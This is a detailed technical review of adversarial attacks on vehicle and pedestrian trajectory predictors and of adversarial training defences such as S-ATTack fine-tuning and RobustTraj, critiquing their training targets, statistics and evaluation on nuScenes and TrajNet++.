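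Li and colleagues argue that hand-set limits of this kind don't capture how complicated real vehicle motion is, and they designed their 2026 attack to work without them.

### The recorded future as the training target

In the min-max formula, the loss compares the forecast from the altered history $X + \delta$ with the recorded future $Y$. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* uses this loss, as do Jiao and colleagues, who justify it by saying that "the perturbation is very small". That is hard to accept with a 1 m budget, especially since they also say that 0.3 m can put a car in the next lane.

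Their method also trains the model to classify each vehicle as going straight, moving left or moving right, and takes the correct class, like the correct path, from the unaltered recording. If the altered history makes the model choose another class, the program gives the classification loss more weight. So when an altered history really does look like the start of a lane change, training penalizes the model more heavily for classifying it as one.

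A large enough perturbation can make the recorded future physically impossible. Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s and its position is recorded every half second, so the positions are 5 m apart. The attack moves the last observed position back by 1 m and the one before it forward by 1 m. The last observed step is now 3 m long, or 6 m/s. The first recorded future position is 6 m from the altered last position, so the car would have to cover the next step at 12 m/s. This requires an acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than a top sports car can reach. If the attack moves each of the two positions by only 0.2 m, the required acceleration is 2.4 m/s², which many ordinary cars can reach.

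Cao and colleagues warned early on, in *AdvDO*, that after a large alteration, one can't tell whether the forecast changed because the model is vulnerable or because the history now shows different driving behavior. In one of their examples, the attack by Zhang and colleagues changed a car's history from driving straight to swerving left.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues made the objection more precise. Their example is a driver who intends to turn left but wants an oncoming autonomous vehicle to expect otherwise. An attack that alters only the history may leave the car at a position and speed from which it can no longer make the turn. The model then correctly predicts that the car won't turn, but the usual calculation counts this as an error because the car turned left in the recording. They conclude that the recorded future "no longer has any connection" to the altered past, so the measured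 error is a poor measure of robustness.

They were writing about evaluation, but the problem is probably worse for training, because a wrong training target changes the model and not just its score. In this example, training would teach the predictor to expect a turn that the car can't make.

Existing attacks partly account for this problem. When Zhang and colleagues check speed, acceleration and jerk, they include three recorded positions after the altered part, so a sharp jump back to the recorded path would exceed the limits. How much this helps depends on how tight the limits are, and limits taken from the data can be very loose.

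### Perturbing the future as well

Schumann and colleagues address this by altering the future together with the past. Their program first computes the acceleration and curvature at every step of the recorded path, both observed and future. It then perturbs all of these controls and runs the vehicle model from the first observed position, so the altered future always starts where the altered history ends. The predictor receives only the altered history. PGD adjusts the controls for 100 rounds.

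A penalty that grows without limit keeps each altered position within 0.9 m of the recording. In half of the tests, including those in the table below, each observed position had to stay close to the recorded position at the same moment. In the other half, only the last observed position had to do so, and the earlier ones could also shift along the recorded path. Future positions only had to stay close to some point on that path, so the car could complete the same turn slightly earlier or later.

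The requirement on the future greatly reduced the perturbations, even though the budget for the history stayed at 0.9 m. These are the results for the ADE attack on Trajectron++, with realistic steering and acceleration in both attacks:

| | ADE | FDE | Largest shift of the history | Mean acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.12 m | 0.28 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Attack on the past only | 1.03 m | 1.60 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
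| Future also constrained | 0.25 m | 0.47 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The attack used nearly the whole budget without the requirement, but with it the largest shift averaged only 15 cm, because a car that strays further can't easily get back to its original turn. The requirement also removed about 85% of the error the attack had added. Much of the apparent vulnerability in this test therefore came from altered histories from which the car could hardly have followed its recorded path.

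The ADE attack may not have found the worst case, though, because an attack on the FDE under the same requirement raised the ADE to 0.58 m, more than twice as much as the attack designed to maximise it. The evidence also covers only one model and 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator, with forecasts reaching only 1.2 seconds ahead. A car has more time to return to its original path over the six seconds that nuScenes predictors forecast, so the requirement might remove less of the error there.

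The method also doesn't fully settle which future is correct. Schumann and colleagues still measure the error against the original recording. Their requirement guarantees that the car can follow nearly the same path, but it may reach points along that path at different times than in the recording. The altered future would be a more consistent training target, since the method ensures that the car can reach it. They suggest fine-tuning on their attacked inputs as future work but didn't try it.

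Altering the future also makes possible the attack that hides a real collision, which they call a false-negative collision attack. Write $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ for the altered history and future of the attacking car, $Y^{\text{ego}}$ for the path of the autonomous vehicle and $\bar{Y}(\cdot)$ for the average of the model's 100 forecasts. In simplified form, the attack looks for

$$\min_{\delta} \; \Big[ \min_t \lVert \tilde{Y}_t - Y^{\text{ego}}_t \rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \bar{Y}_t(\tilde{X}) - \bar{Y}_t(X) \rVert \Big].$$

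The first term steers the car towards the autonomous vehicle. The second keeps the forecast close to the one the model made from the original history.

With realistic steering and acceleration, 72.3% of the altered paths ended in a collision, but only 1.8% of the model's forecasts contained one. The largest shift in the observed history averaged 5 to 7 cm. The autonomous vehicle would have 1.2 seconds or less to react.

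It is less clear that the predictor is at fault. The second term is zero if the attack leaves the history unchanged, and changing only the future can make the first term small. The attack could therefore succeed without altering the model's input, because the driver swerves later, which no predictor could foresee from the history. The 72.3% mainly measures how often a turning car could still hit the oncoming vehicle. A fairer criticism of the model is that it gave this possibility so little weight.

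The attack is still a good test of the training target. Fine-tuning a model on these examples with the recorded future as the right answer would teach it that the car passes safely when it actually crashes.

### Sensor errors and altered driving

Whether the recorded future is correct depends on what the perturbation represents, which can be a measurement error or a real change in how someone moved.

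If the perturbation is a measurement error, the person or car followed the original path and only the recorded positions are wrong. The true future is unchanged, so the reused target is right, however large the error. The localisation errors that Saadatnejad and colleagues cite are of this kind, as is the attack in *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which places objects near a vehicle to disturb the measurements of another car's LiDAR (laser scanner). Limits on acceleration are also less relevant here, because measured positions can jump in ways the car itself never does.

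If someone really drives the altered path, the car ends the history in a different place and may have a different speed and heading. Zhang and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues and both papers by Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who does this. The recorded future is then correct only if the car can still follow it and the driver chooses to. An attacker who fakes a lane change and then carries on straight would meet both conditions. An ordinary driver who moved the same way might really be changing lanes, and the recording doesn't show what that driver would do next.

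The vehicle methods therefore defend against altered driving with a training target that suits sensor errors. The pedestrian experiment is more consistent, since its 0.2 m budget comes from localisation error and it fine-tunes with perturbations of only 3 cm. Even 3 cm isn't negligible if the pedestrian really moved that way, because it can shift the simple predictor's forecast of the final position by 0.75 m, compared with Directional Pooling's usual final error of 1.23 m.

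A predictor receives the same numbers whether a small deviation is a measurement error or a real change in movement, so it can't distinguish the two. Reusing the recorded future as the training target teaches it to treat every small deviation as a measurement error. That is sensible for a robot with poor localisation, but a predictor in a car with accurate sensors would learn to ignore real changes in movement.

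One version of the *AdvDO* attack largely avoids the problem for driven paths. It alters the earlier history but keeps the car's final observed position, speed and heading fixed, so the car can still follow the recorded future exactly. Across two predictors, each with and without a map, this version was much weaker, adding between a fifth and just under half as much error as the version that could also change the final state. Most of the stronger attack's effect therefore came from changes that also make the recorded future doubtful. Cao and colleagues used the stronger version for their adversarial training.

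## Fine-tuning a pedestrian predictor on collision attacks

Saadatnejad and colleagues fine-tuned one of their six pedestrian models, Directional Pooling, because it had the lowest collision rate on clean data. Fine-tuning more than halved the collision rate under attack. It also slightly reduced collisions on clean data, but that reduction is so small that it could be due to chance.

### The procedure

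They took the trained model, ran S-ATTack with a budget of 3 cm, and continued training on a mixture of the original data and the attacked inputs. They describe this as similar to the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose formula trains on attacked inputs alone. If $p$ is the share of attacked inputs, a mixture changes the objective to

$$\min_\theta \; (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, X, Y)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, X+\delta, Y)\big].$$

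The 2021 paper doesn't give the number of epochs, the value of $p$, or the future trajectory used as the training target. It also doesn't specify whether the program recomputed the perturbations as the weights changed. A larger $p$ would probably increase robustness and reduce accuracy further, so other mixtures might have done better or worse.

The loss matters too. Kothari and colleagues, who designed Directional Pooling, had it output a normal distribution over the next velocity at each step. Their training maximises the probability of the velocities in the recording:

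$$L = -\sum_t \log P(v_t \mid \mu_t, \sigma_t, \rho_t),$$

where $\mu_t$, $\sigma_t$ and $\rho_t$ are the predicted mean, spread and correlation of the two velocity components. If the fine-tuning kept this loss and the recorded future, nothing in it rewarded the model for avoiding a collision. The attack looked for collisions, and training then pulled the forecast back towards a path on which people rarely collide.

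For comparison, Saadatnejad and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on histories with random noise instead of S-ATTack's perturbations.

### The results

| Directional Pooling | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, attacked (3 cm) | ADE, clean | FDE, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.3% | 37.3% | 0.57 m | 1.23 m |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 7.5% | 36.1% | 0.57 m | 1.23 m |
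| Fine-tuned on S-ATTack | 6.5% | 14.7% | 0.60 m | 1.28 m |

The collision rate under attack fell by 22.6 percentage points, or 61%. This drop is far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.5 points on a test set of this size.

The baseline for the fine-tuned model's 14.7% is 37.3%, the original model's rate with the same 3 cm budget. The 88% in the earlier attack results is for a 0.2 m budget, so most of the drop from 88% to 14.7% is due to the weaker attack rather than fine-tuning. The results table has no figure for the fine-tuned model at 0.2 m.

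The attacked rate also counts collisions predicted on clean data as successful attacks, because S-ATTack starts from the unaltered history and stops at the first predicted collision. The attack itself added 30.0 percentage points before fine-tuning and 8.2 afterwards, a 73% reduction, so the defence looks better by this measure. However, the attacked rate after fine-tuning is still more than twice the clean rate, and perturbations of about 3 cm produced a collision in roughly one in eleven of the scenes that had none without an attack.

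Fine-tuning raised the errors on clean data by 5% (ADE) and 4% (FDE). These increases are small, but the model had gained only a little accuracy from using information about neighbours in the first place. On interacting pedestrians, Kothari and colleagues' network with no social component had almost the same errors as the fine-tuned model, though it predicted about twice as many collisions.

### Could the gain on clean data be chance?

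Saadatnejad and colleagues report the clean improvement as 11% in their text and 10.4% in their table, a difference probably due to rounding. Both figures are relative reductions in the collision rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points.

Whether that is more than sampling error depends on the number of test scenes. The real-world part of the TrajNet++ test set contains 3,146 scenes, of which Kothari and colleagues classify 1,676 as interacting. Saadatnejad and colleagues don't specify which they used. If each model had been tested on its own $n$ independent scenes, the standard error of the difference between collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ would be

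$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

This gives 0.9 points for 1,676 scenes and 0.6 points for 3,146. The 95% interval for the gain includes zero in both cases, running from about −0.9 to 2.5 points with the smaller set and from −0.5 to 2.1 with the larger one.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because both models predicted the same scenes and probably failed in many of the same ones. With 1,676 scenes, the rates correspond to about 122 collisions before fine-tuning and 109 afterwards. Chance would be unlikely to produce this drop of 13 if fine-tuning removed 20 collisions and created 7 new ones, but could easily produce it if fine-tuning removed 60 and created 47. The published totals fit both cases, so telling them apart would require the results for individual scenes.

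The 3,146 test scenes aren't independent. They come from recordings in the ETH and UCY datasets, which together contain about 1,530 pedestrians, so many people must appear in more than one scene. The experiment also perturbed each person in a scene in turn, which increases the number of samples but adds little independent evidence.

A model's collision rate varies between training runs. When Kothari and colleagues trained Directional Pooling five times, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Saadatnejad and colleagues report one figure per model and no spread across runs. Two fine-tuning runs from the same starting weights would probably differ less than two complete training runs, but some of the 0.8 points may still be due to chance.

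Overall, this is weak evidence for a small gain. Even if the gain is real, there seem to be easier ways to get it. Kothari and colleagues changed the ordinary training loss to count only the error for the main pedestrian in each scene instead of everyone's. They suspected that counting the neighbours, many of whom stand still or walk straight, biased the model towards such motion. The change cut collisions on real data from 7.4% to 5.4%, two and a half times the reduction from adversarial fine-tuning. It also lowered the ADE from 0.59 m to 0.56 m, whereas adversarial fine-tuning raised it.

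The overall rate also combines different kinds of scene. Among the interacting test scenes, 645 show people walking in a group and 480 show someone facing an oncoming pedestrian, with some overlap. The benchmark defines a group partly by an average distance of at most one metre, so a small forecast error can put two companions within the 0.2 m that counts as a collision. Fine-tuning might therefore have helped mainly with companions, or mainly with strangers who had to step around each other, the case most people would call collision avoidance. According to the benchmark's competition page, AIcrowd's *Trajnet++ (A Trajectory Forecasting Challenge)*, the evaluation reports results separately for each type of scene, but Saadatnejad and colleagues published only the total.

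### What the random-noise comparison rules out

The noise-trained model also received extra training, but its collision rate under attack fell by only 1.2 points, which is within sampling error. If both models trained for about the same length of time, then extra training doesn't explain the drop to 14.7%.

A more interesting possibility is that any disturbance of the input would have worked. The paper doesn't state the size of the noise used for fine-tuning, but suppose it was uniform within 3 cm in each coordinate, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7 cm. For the simple predictor that extends the last observed step, the forecast twelve steps ahead is $13X_9 - 12X_8$, so the noise would shift each coordinate of the final position with a standard deviation of

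$$\sqrt{13^2 + 12^2} \times 1.7 \text{ cm} \approx 31 \text{ cm}.$$

That is a large disturbance, though it would rarely push one person's path into another's. If Directional Pooling reacts at all similarly, the noise was strong enough that relying less on the last step would have helped the model. Yet the attack remained almost as effective, so the aim of the perturbations evidently mattered.

S-ATTack's perturbations differ from noise in two ways: they follow the model's gradients, and they lead to a collision. The comparison with noise doesn't show which difference mattered. Fine-tuning on perturbations that maximise the displacement error, with the same 3 cm limit, would have separated their effects. If that had also brought the collision rate under attack down to about 15%, the collision objective would have contributed very little. Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that their examples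 contain useful information about avoiding collisions, but without this test the conclusion goes a bit further than the evidence.

### Was the attack recomputed for the fine-tuned model?

A defence can look strong simply because the test reuses perturbations computed against the original model. In Saadatnejad and colleagues' transfer tests, perturbations computed against Social-LSTM caused collisions in 40.8% of scenes when fed to an undefended Social-GAN, compared with 85.0% for a direct attack on Social-GAN. A fine-tuned model is much closer to its original than Social-GAN is to Social-LSTM, so the reused perturbations would probably transfer better, but some of the apparent protection could still be an artefact of the test.

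The paper doesn't explicitly state that the attack in the results table was recomputed for the fine-tuned model, but one of its examples suggests so. In that scene, the original model predicts a collision after an average shift of 6.6, presumably in centimetres, while the fine-tuned model "cannot be attacked even with a large perturbation". This makes sense only if the attack was rerun on the new weights. The example must also have used a budget above 3 cm, since a 3 cm limit per coordinate allows a shift of at most 4.2 cm, along the diagonal. The protection therefore extended beyond the training budget in at least this scene, but a single scene chosen as an illustration is weak evidence of how often that happens.

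### One model, one benchmark

The abstracts of the 2021 paper and the 2022 journal version both state that the attack can "increase the social understanding of state-of-the-art models", but the fine-tuning results cover only Directional Pooling on TrajNet++. The perturbations often transfer between models, so the models probably share some weaknesses, and fine-tuning could well help the others too. It is hard to guess how much, since some had more room to improve. Social-GAN, for instance, had nearly twice Directional Pooling's collision rate on clean data.

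Research on vehicles gives some support to the general approach. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, but Not Everywhere* modified driving scenes so that predictors forecast cars leaving the road, and succeeded in more than 60% of the scenes in current benchmarks. Using the modified scenes to make the models more robust reduced the off-road rate by 30–40%. As with collisions, one can recognise this failure without comparing the forecast to the recorded future. But the method generates new scenes instead of shifting recorded positions by a few centimetres, so it doesn't replicate the pedestrian experiment.

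Several of the same researchers have since become more cautious. In their later work on certified prediction, Bahari and colleagues call earlier methods for making trajectory predictors robust "heuristic" and point out that these methods offer no guarantees.

### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

The main advantage of fine-tuning is that it takes little computing time. Saadatnejad and colleagues trained Directional Pooling on recordings from ETH, UCY and WildTrack, which provide 12,829 scenes in the benchmark's training split. Kothari and colleagues found that the model takes 0.022 seconds to predict a scene. At that speed, predicting every training scene once takes about five minutes, while running 100 rounds of an attack on one person per scene takes almost eight hours.

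Suppose a model needs 25 passes through the data to learn from scratch. Attacking the inputs on every pass would take about eight days. Training on clean data for 25 passes and then fine-tuning on attacked inputs for two would take about 18 hours, or 16 if the clean model already exists. These times are rough because they leave out the gradient calculations and assume one scene at a time, whereas real training processes many scenes in parallel. The ratio of about eleven to one between full adversarial training and clean training plus fine-tuning should be more reliable than the absolute times, but it depends on how many passes the fine-tuning needs.

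Stopping at the first collision saves computation only when the attack succeeds, because an unsuccessful attack uses all 100 rounds. With a 3 cm budget, the attack failed in 63% of test scenes before fine-tuning and in 85% afterwards. Each pass therefore takes more computation as the model becomes more robust.

Starting from a trained model also makes collision attacks more informative, because a perturbation that causes an untrained network to predict crossing paths reveals nothing about the mistakes a trained model would make.

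A short fine-tuning run may leave the model close to where it started. If the original model depends too heavily on the last observed positions, a few passes may correct the most common collisions without changing that dependence much. Training from scratch on attacked inputs could produce a different model, perhaps more robust and perhaps less accurate on clean data. Saadatnejad and colleagues didn't train such a model for comparison, so it is unclear whether the remaining 14.7% reflects a limit of fine-tuning, of the training examples or of Directional Pooling itself.

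## Adversarial training of predictors that output several possible futures

Many vehicle predictors sample several possible futures at random. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, plain adversarial training made such models somewhat more robust but raised their error on clean data by about a third. Cao and colleagues blamed the random sampling, which gives the attack unreliable gradients, and the noisy training inputs, which can lead a model to ignore the history. Their method, RobustTraj, gave much better results, mostly because of one change to the attack used in training. It is less clear how well the defended models would withstand an attack designed specifically against them.

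### How these models produce several futures

AgentFormer, the main model in the experiments, is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). For each vehicle, it draws a list of random numbers called a latent code, $Z$, which represents the driver's intent. A decoder network turns the code and the encoded history into a path, so one code might produce a left turn and another a path straight ahead.

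During training, as *AgentFormer* (2021) explains, the codes come from a network $q$ that sees the recorded future as well as the history. Another network, the prior $p(Z|X)$, sees only the history and learns to output a similar distribution of codes, with mean $\mu(X)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(X)$. Cao and colleagues write the training loss as

$$L_{\text{total}} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(Y|Z,X)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(Z|Y,X)\,\|\,p(Z|X)\big) + \min_k \lVert \hat{Y}^{(k)} - Y \rVert^2.$$

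The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the recorded future. The KL term measures how much the distribution of codes given the recorded future differs from the prior. The last term counts only the error of the best forecast, so the other forecasts can cover different possibilities.

Social-GAN, an older model in the same experiments, turns random noise into paths and trains against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated paths from real ones. Its loss also includes the best-forecast term. Plain adversarial training uses the same losses but replaces $X$ with the attacked history $X+\delta$.

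### Sampling makes the gradient unreliable

The gradient that PGD computes depends on which latent codes the model draws, because different codes give different forecasts. If the attack targets only the best of several forecasts, meaning the one closest to the true path, that forecast may also be a left turn at one step and a straight path at the next. Later steps may then undo the progress of earlier ones.

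Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how much unreliable gradients can flatter a defence. Of nine defences for image classifiers that they examined, seven depended on gradients that were of little use to an attacker. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. For models with random components, they averaged the gradient over many draws $\eta_i$ of the randomness:

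$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[J(X+\delta,\eta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta\, J(X+\delta,\eta_i).$$

Suppose the gradient for one coordinate is normally distributed across draws, with a standard deviation three times its mean. A single draw has the correct sign only 63% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 93% but takes 20 times as much computation.

RobustTraj avoids the sampling instead. Its "deterministic attack" uses the most likely latent code, which for a normal distribution is the mean:

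$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \lVert \hat{Y}(X+\delta,\hat{Z}) - Y\rVert^2, \qquad \hat{Z}=\mu(X+\delta).$$

The same history now always gives the same gradient, and computing it takes only one draw. The gradient also passes through the prior, so the attack can exploit how changes to the history affect the code.

The drawback is that the attack targets only one forecast, so it could push that forecast far off course while another of the five stays close to the recorded path. The attack may also not match how AgentFormer works at test time, when the original model takes its codes from a separately trained sampler that favours diverse futures. Cao and colleagues describe drawing codes from the prior, but their best-of-five error on clean data, 1.86 m, is the same as the published result for the model with the sampler. If they used the sampler in their tests, the attacked forecast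 might not have been among the five they scored.

### Noisy histories can teach the model to ignore them

The perturbation budget limits how far each position can move, but not how much the encoded history $f(X+\delta)$ can change. Ordinary training doesn't stop the network from magnifying a small shift into a large one, so the decoder may receive a very noisy encoding of the past. It may then learn to rely on the latent code instead, because during training the code comes from a network that has seen the recorded future. If it does, the model will predict badly at test time, when the code has to be chosen from the history alone.

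Cao and colleagues demonstrated the extreme case with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a CVAE to complete each image from its top-left quadrant. When they trained it on clean quadrants, its completions depended strongly on the quadrant it received, but when they added adversarial noise during training, the model stopped using its input and drew the same digit whatever quadrant it received, as long as the latent code stayed the same.

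They measured this with a separate classifier that recognised digits with 99% accuracy. For each of 10,000 test images, the CVAE produced ten completions, and the classifier estimated the probability that each one showed the original digit. The average probability fell as the training noise increased. Random black and white specks also lowered it, but adversarial noise had a stronger effect.

The vehicle models clearly didn't collapse to this extent. Over the twelve predicted steps, a car travelling at 10 m/s is on average 32.5 m further from its starting point than a parked car. A model that ignored the history would have to guess each car's speed and heading, and with five guesses it could hardly match AgentFormer's average error of 2.52 m on clean data after plain adversarial training. A milder version of the problem may still explain part of the lost accuracy.

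RobustTraj counters it with a penalty on changes in the encoded history,

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lVert f(X+\delta^*) - f(X)\rVert_2,$$

and with an ordinary loss on clean data. The full training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{total}}(X+\delta^*,Y) + L_{\text{total}}(X,Y) + \beta\,L_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

On its own, the penalty would be smallest for an encoder that gave the same output for every history, which is the failure it is meant to prevent. The two prediction losses discourage this because such an encoder would predict badly. The clean loss also trains the model on a fixed set of examples, whereas the attacked inputs change with the weights.

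### Extra trajectories from a vehicle model

RobustTraj also enlarges the training set with new trajectories. For each vehicle in a scene, the program picks a direction at random (forward, backward, left or right) and alters the driving controls to move the vehicle that way, using the same kind of vehicle model as the *AdvDO* attack. The program minimises

$$(X - X_{\text{aug}})\cdot \bar{d} \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{n-1}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\lVert X_{\text{aug}} - X_i\rVert + 1},$$

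where $X_{\text{aug}}$ is the new path, $\bar{d}$ is the chosen direction and $\gamma$ is a weight. The first term moves the vehicle in that direction. The second keeps it away from the others, since each neighbour contributes 0.5 at a distance of 1 m but only 0.1 at 9 m. A limit on the total shift keeps the vehicle in its lane.

This procedure produces more varied driving but, unlike the attack, doesn't search for the model's mistakes. The added variety should help a predictor even if nobody attacks it.

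### Results on nuScenes

Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer for 50 epochs and Social-GAN for 100, apparently from scratch rather than by fine-tuning. The training attack used only two PGD steps, which takes far less computation than the 100 rounds of S-ATTack. In a separate comparison, one step gave worse results, but more than two made little difference. The test attack used 20 steps, by which point its effect had levelled off. The table gives the best-of-five ADE in metres. The clean errors differ slightly between the two budgets because each budget had its own trained model.

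| Model and training | Clean (0.5 m version) | Attacked, 0.5 m | Clean (1 m version) | Attacked, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, clean data only | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| AgentFormer, plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.56 | 6.81 |
| AgentFormer, RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |
| Social-GAN, clean data only | 4.80 | 10.52 | 4.80 | 20.15 |
| Social-GAN, plain adversarial training | 6.43 | 8.34 | 6.55 | 14.63 |
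| Social-GAN, RobustTraj | 4.95 | 5.20 | 5.07 | 6.94 |

At 0.5 m, RobustTraj reduced AgentFormer's error under attack by 46% and raised its clean error by about 3%. It also did better than the smoothing and data-augmentation defences that Zhang and colleagues proposed. At 1 m, it reduced the error under attack by 67%.

The average error hides some remaining failures. The miss rate is the share of vehicles for which no forecast stays close to the recorded path. With a 1 m budget, the attack raised the miss rate from 29% to 88% for the undefended AgentFormer and from 31% to 51% for the version defended with RobustTraj.

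The 3% loss of accuracy on clean data is probably an underestimate, because the comparison model wasn't trained on the extra trajectories. *AdvDO* added similar trajectories to AgentFormer's ordinary training, without adversarial training, and reduced its clean ADE from 1.83 m to 1.69 m. RobustTraj's 1.91 m is 13% higher than that. The two papers have slightly different baselines, so this is a rough estimate, but it seems a better measure of how much clean accuracy is lost by making the model robust.

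In a second set of results for plain adversarial training, *AdvDO* reports that training AgentFormer on the paper's own attack reduced the attacked ADE from 3.39 m to 2.54 m. On clean data, however, the miss rate rose from 28.2% to 35.1%, and the share of forecasts that left the road rose from 4.7% to 8.1%. Training on the attack of Zhang and colleagues made the model more vulnerable to that attack, raising the ADE from 2.34 m to 2.72 m. Cao and colleagues suspect that the unrealistic paths in those training examples caused this increase.

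The two papers' headline figures do not seem directly comparable. *AdvDO* reports a 54% gain in robustness, which appears to be the share of the attack's added error that training removed: (3.39 − 2.54)/(3.39 − 1.83). The 46% for RobustTraj is a share of the total error, and would be 73% if calculated the same way as the *AdvDO* figure.

These results are for models from 2021 and earlier. Even without a defence, newer predictors differ widely in how much an attack raises their error. In *STEP*, a 1 m attack raised the error of ADAPT by about 34%, while the errors of Autobot and Wayformer rose more than sixfold. A 1 m attack raised the error of the RobustTraj version of AgentFormer by 47%. The attacks and datasets differ, so this doesn't show that ADAPT is more robust, but architecture may matter as much as adversarial training.

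### Which parts of the method mattered

Cao and colleagues tested the parts separately on the smaller mini-AgentFormer. They also trained it on two other attacks that avoid random sampling. The "context attack" changes the encoded history as much as possible, and the "latent attack" does the same to the distribution of latent codes, but neither directly targets forecast error.

| Training of mini-AgentFormer | Clean (0.5 m version) | Attacked, 0.5 m | Clean (1 m version) | Attacked, 1 m |
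|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 | 6.86 | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Latent attack | 2.55 | 4.10 | 2.70 | 4.71 |
| Context attack | 2.47 | 3.94 | 2.59 | 4.78 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Deterministic attack + penalty | 2.29 | 3.76 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| … + clean loss | 2.23 | 3.71 | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| … + extra trajectories | 2.14 | 3.69 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

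Changing the attack accounts for about 90% of the improvement in robustness over plain adversarial training. At 1 m, it lowered the attacked error from 9.20 m to 4.35 m, and the other parts together lowered it further to 3.82 m. Those parts mainly restored accuracy on clean data. At 0.5 m, they reduced the clean error by 0.47 m, with the penalty contributing 0.32 m. The experiment added the parts in a fixed order, so the clean loss might have looked more important if added first.

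The results for the latent and context attacks support the explanation based on unreliable gradients. These attacks have quite different goals from the deterministic attack, yet training on them worked nearly as well. All three have gradients that random sampling doesn't disturb.

Plain adversarial training was at a particular disadvantage because, with only two PGD steps per example, errors in the gradient have little chance to cancel out. Averaging the gradient over several draws, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended in 2018, might have closed much of the gap. A model trained this way would have been a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

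At 0.5 m, without the clean loss or the extra trajectories, the clean error was 2.61 m with no penalty, 2.19 m with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.01 and 2.57 m with a weight of 10. It is surprising that such a small weight helped so much and one a thousand times larger hardly helped at all. Part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, since the paper reports only one figure per setting. If so, the smaller differences in the table above, such as the 0.09 m from the extra trajectories, are also uncertain.

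### Testing with the attack used in training

The main tests seem to use the same deterministic attack that RobustTraj trains on, with more steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, warns that testing with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness, because the model may have adapted to that particular attack. The extra steps make it less likely that the attack stopped too early, but they don't remove this concern.

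Doubling the attack budget from 0.5 m to 1 m raised the error of the undefended AgentFormer under attack from 5.09 m to 8.57 m, but that of the RobustTraj version only from 2.73 m to 2.86 m. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that doesn't improve with a larger budget as a sign of misleading gradients. The small increase for RobustTraj is therefore suspicious, but it isn't conclusive, because the two figures come from different models, each trained for its own budget. The model trained for 1 m may simply have learned to give less weight to the latest positions. Attacking one model with steadily larger budgets would be a more informative test.

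Such checks can give reason to doubt a defence, but they can't show that it works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual signs miss some cases of misleading gradients, particularly in networks that contain random noise. A stronger test would be an attack that tries to increase the error of the best of five forecasts, which is what the benchmark measures, using a gradient averaged over many random draws. If this attack also failed, the low errors in the main table would be much more convincing.

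Cao and colleagues did provide a partial check by testing the same models against Zhang and colleagues' attack, which adds limits on speed and acceleration. These are the best-of-five ADEs in metres:

| Training | AgentFormer, 0.5 m | AgentFormer, 1 m | Social-GAN, 0.5 m | Social-GAN, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.62 | 3.34 | 6.45 | 8.08 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.86 | 3.52 | 6.99 | 8.66 |
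| RobustTraj | 2.14 | 2.21 | 5.01 | 5.49 |

RobustTraj still helped, reducing AgentFormer's error by 18% at 0.5 m and 34% at 1 m. Plain adversarial training made both models perform worse than they did with no defence. Its gains in the main test therefore depended on the attack used there, and against this attack its loss of clean accuracy outweighed any protection it gave.

The check is limited because Zhang and colleagues' attack is weaker and has much the same goal. It also searches within the same position budget, so it doesn't test perturbations outside the range RobustTraj trained on. The check does make it less likely that the defence works only against the exact attack used in training.

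### The planner test

The last experiment connected AgentFormer to a planner that chooses the autonomous vehicle's path and keeps revising it. Because the attacker had to mislead a series of forecasts, the attack searched for one continuous path that maximised the total prediction error over several consecutive moments, with a budget of 1 m. It averaged the gradient over random draws, which makes it better suited to a sampling model.

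The vehicle crashed in ten cases with the undefended model and avoided all ten collisions with RobustTraj. In one of the scenes the paper illustrates, the vehicle still crashed with a model that used an earlier defence, which combined data augmentation with smoothing, so replacing the predictor was not always enough to prevent a crash.

RobustTraj's zero collisions in the ten cases are encouraging, but the sample included only cases in which the undefended model crashed. Any other model could therefore only match or improve on its 100% collision rate, and the sample can't include scenes in which RobustTraj causes a crash that the undefended model would have avoided. Even if the ten cases were a random sample of attacked scenes, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

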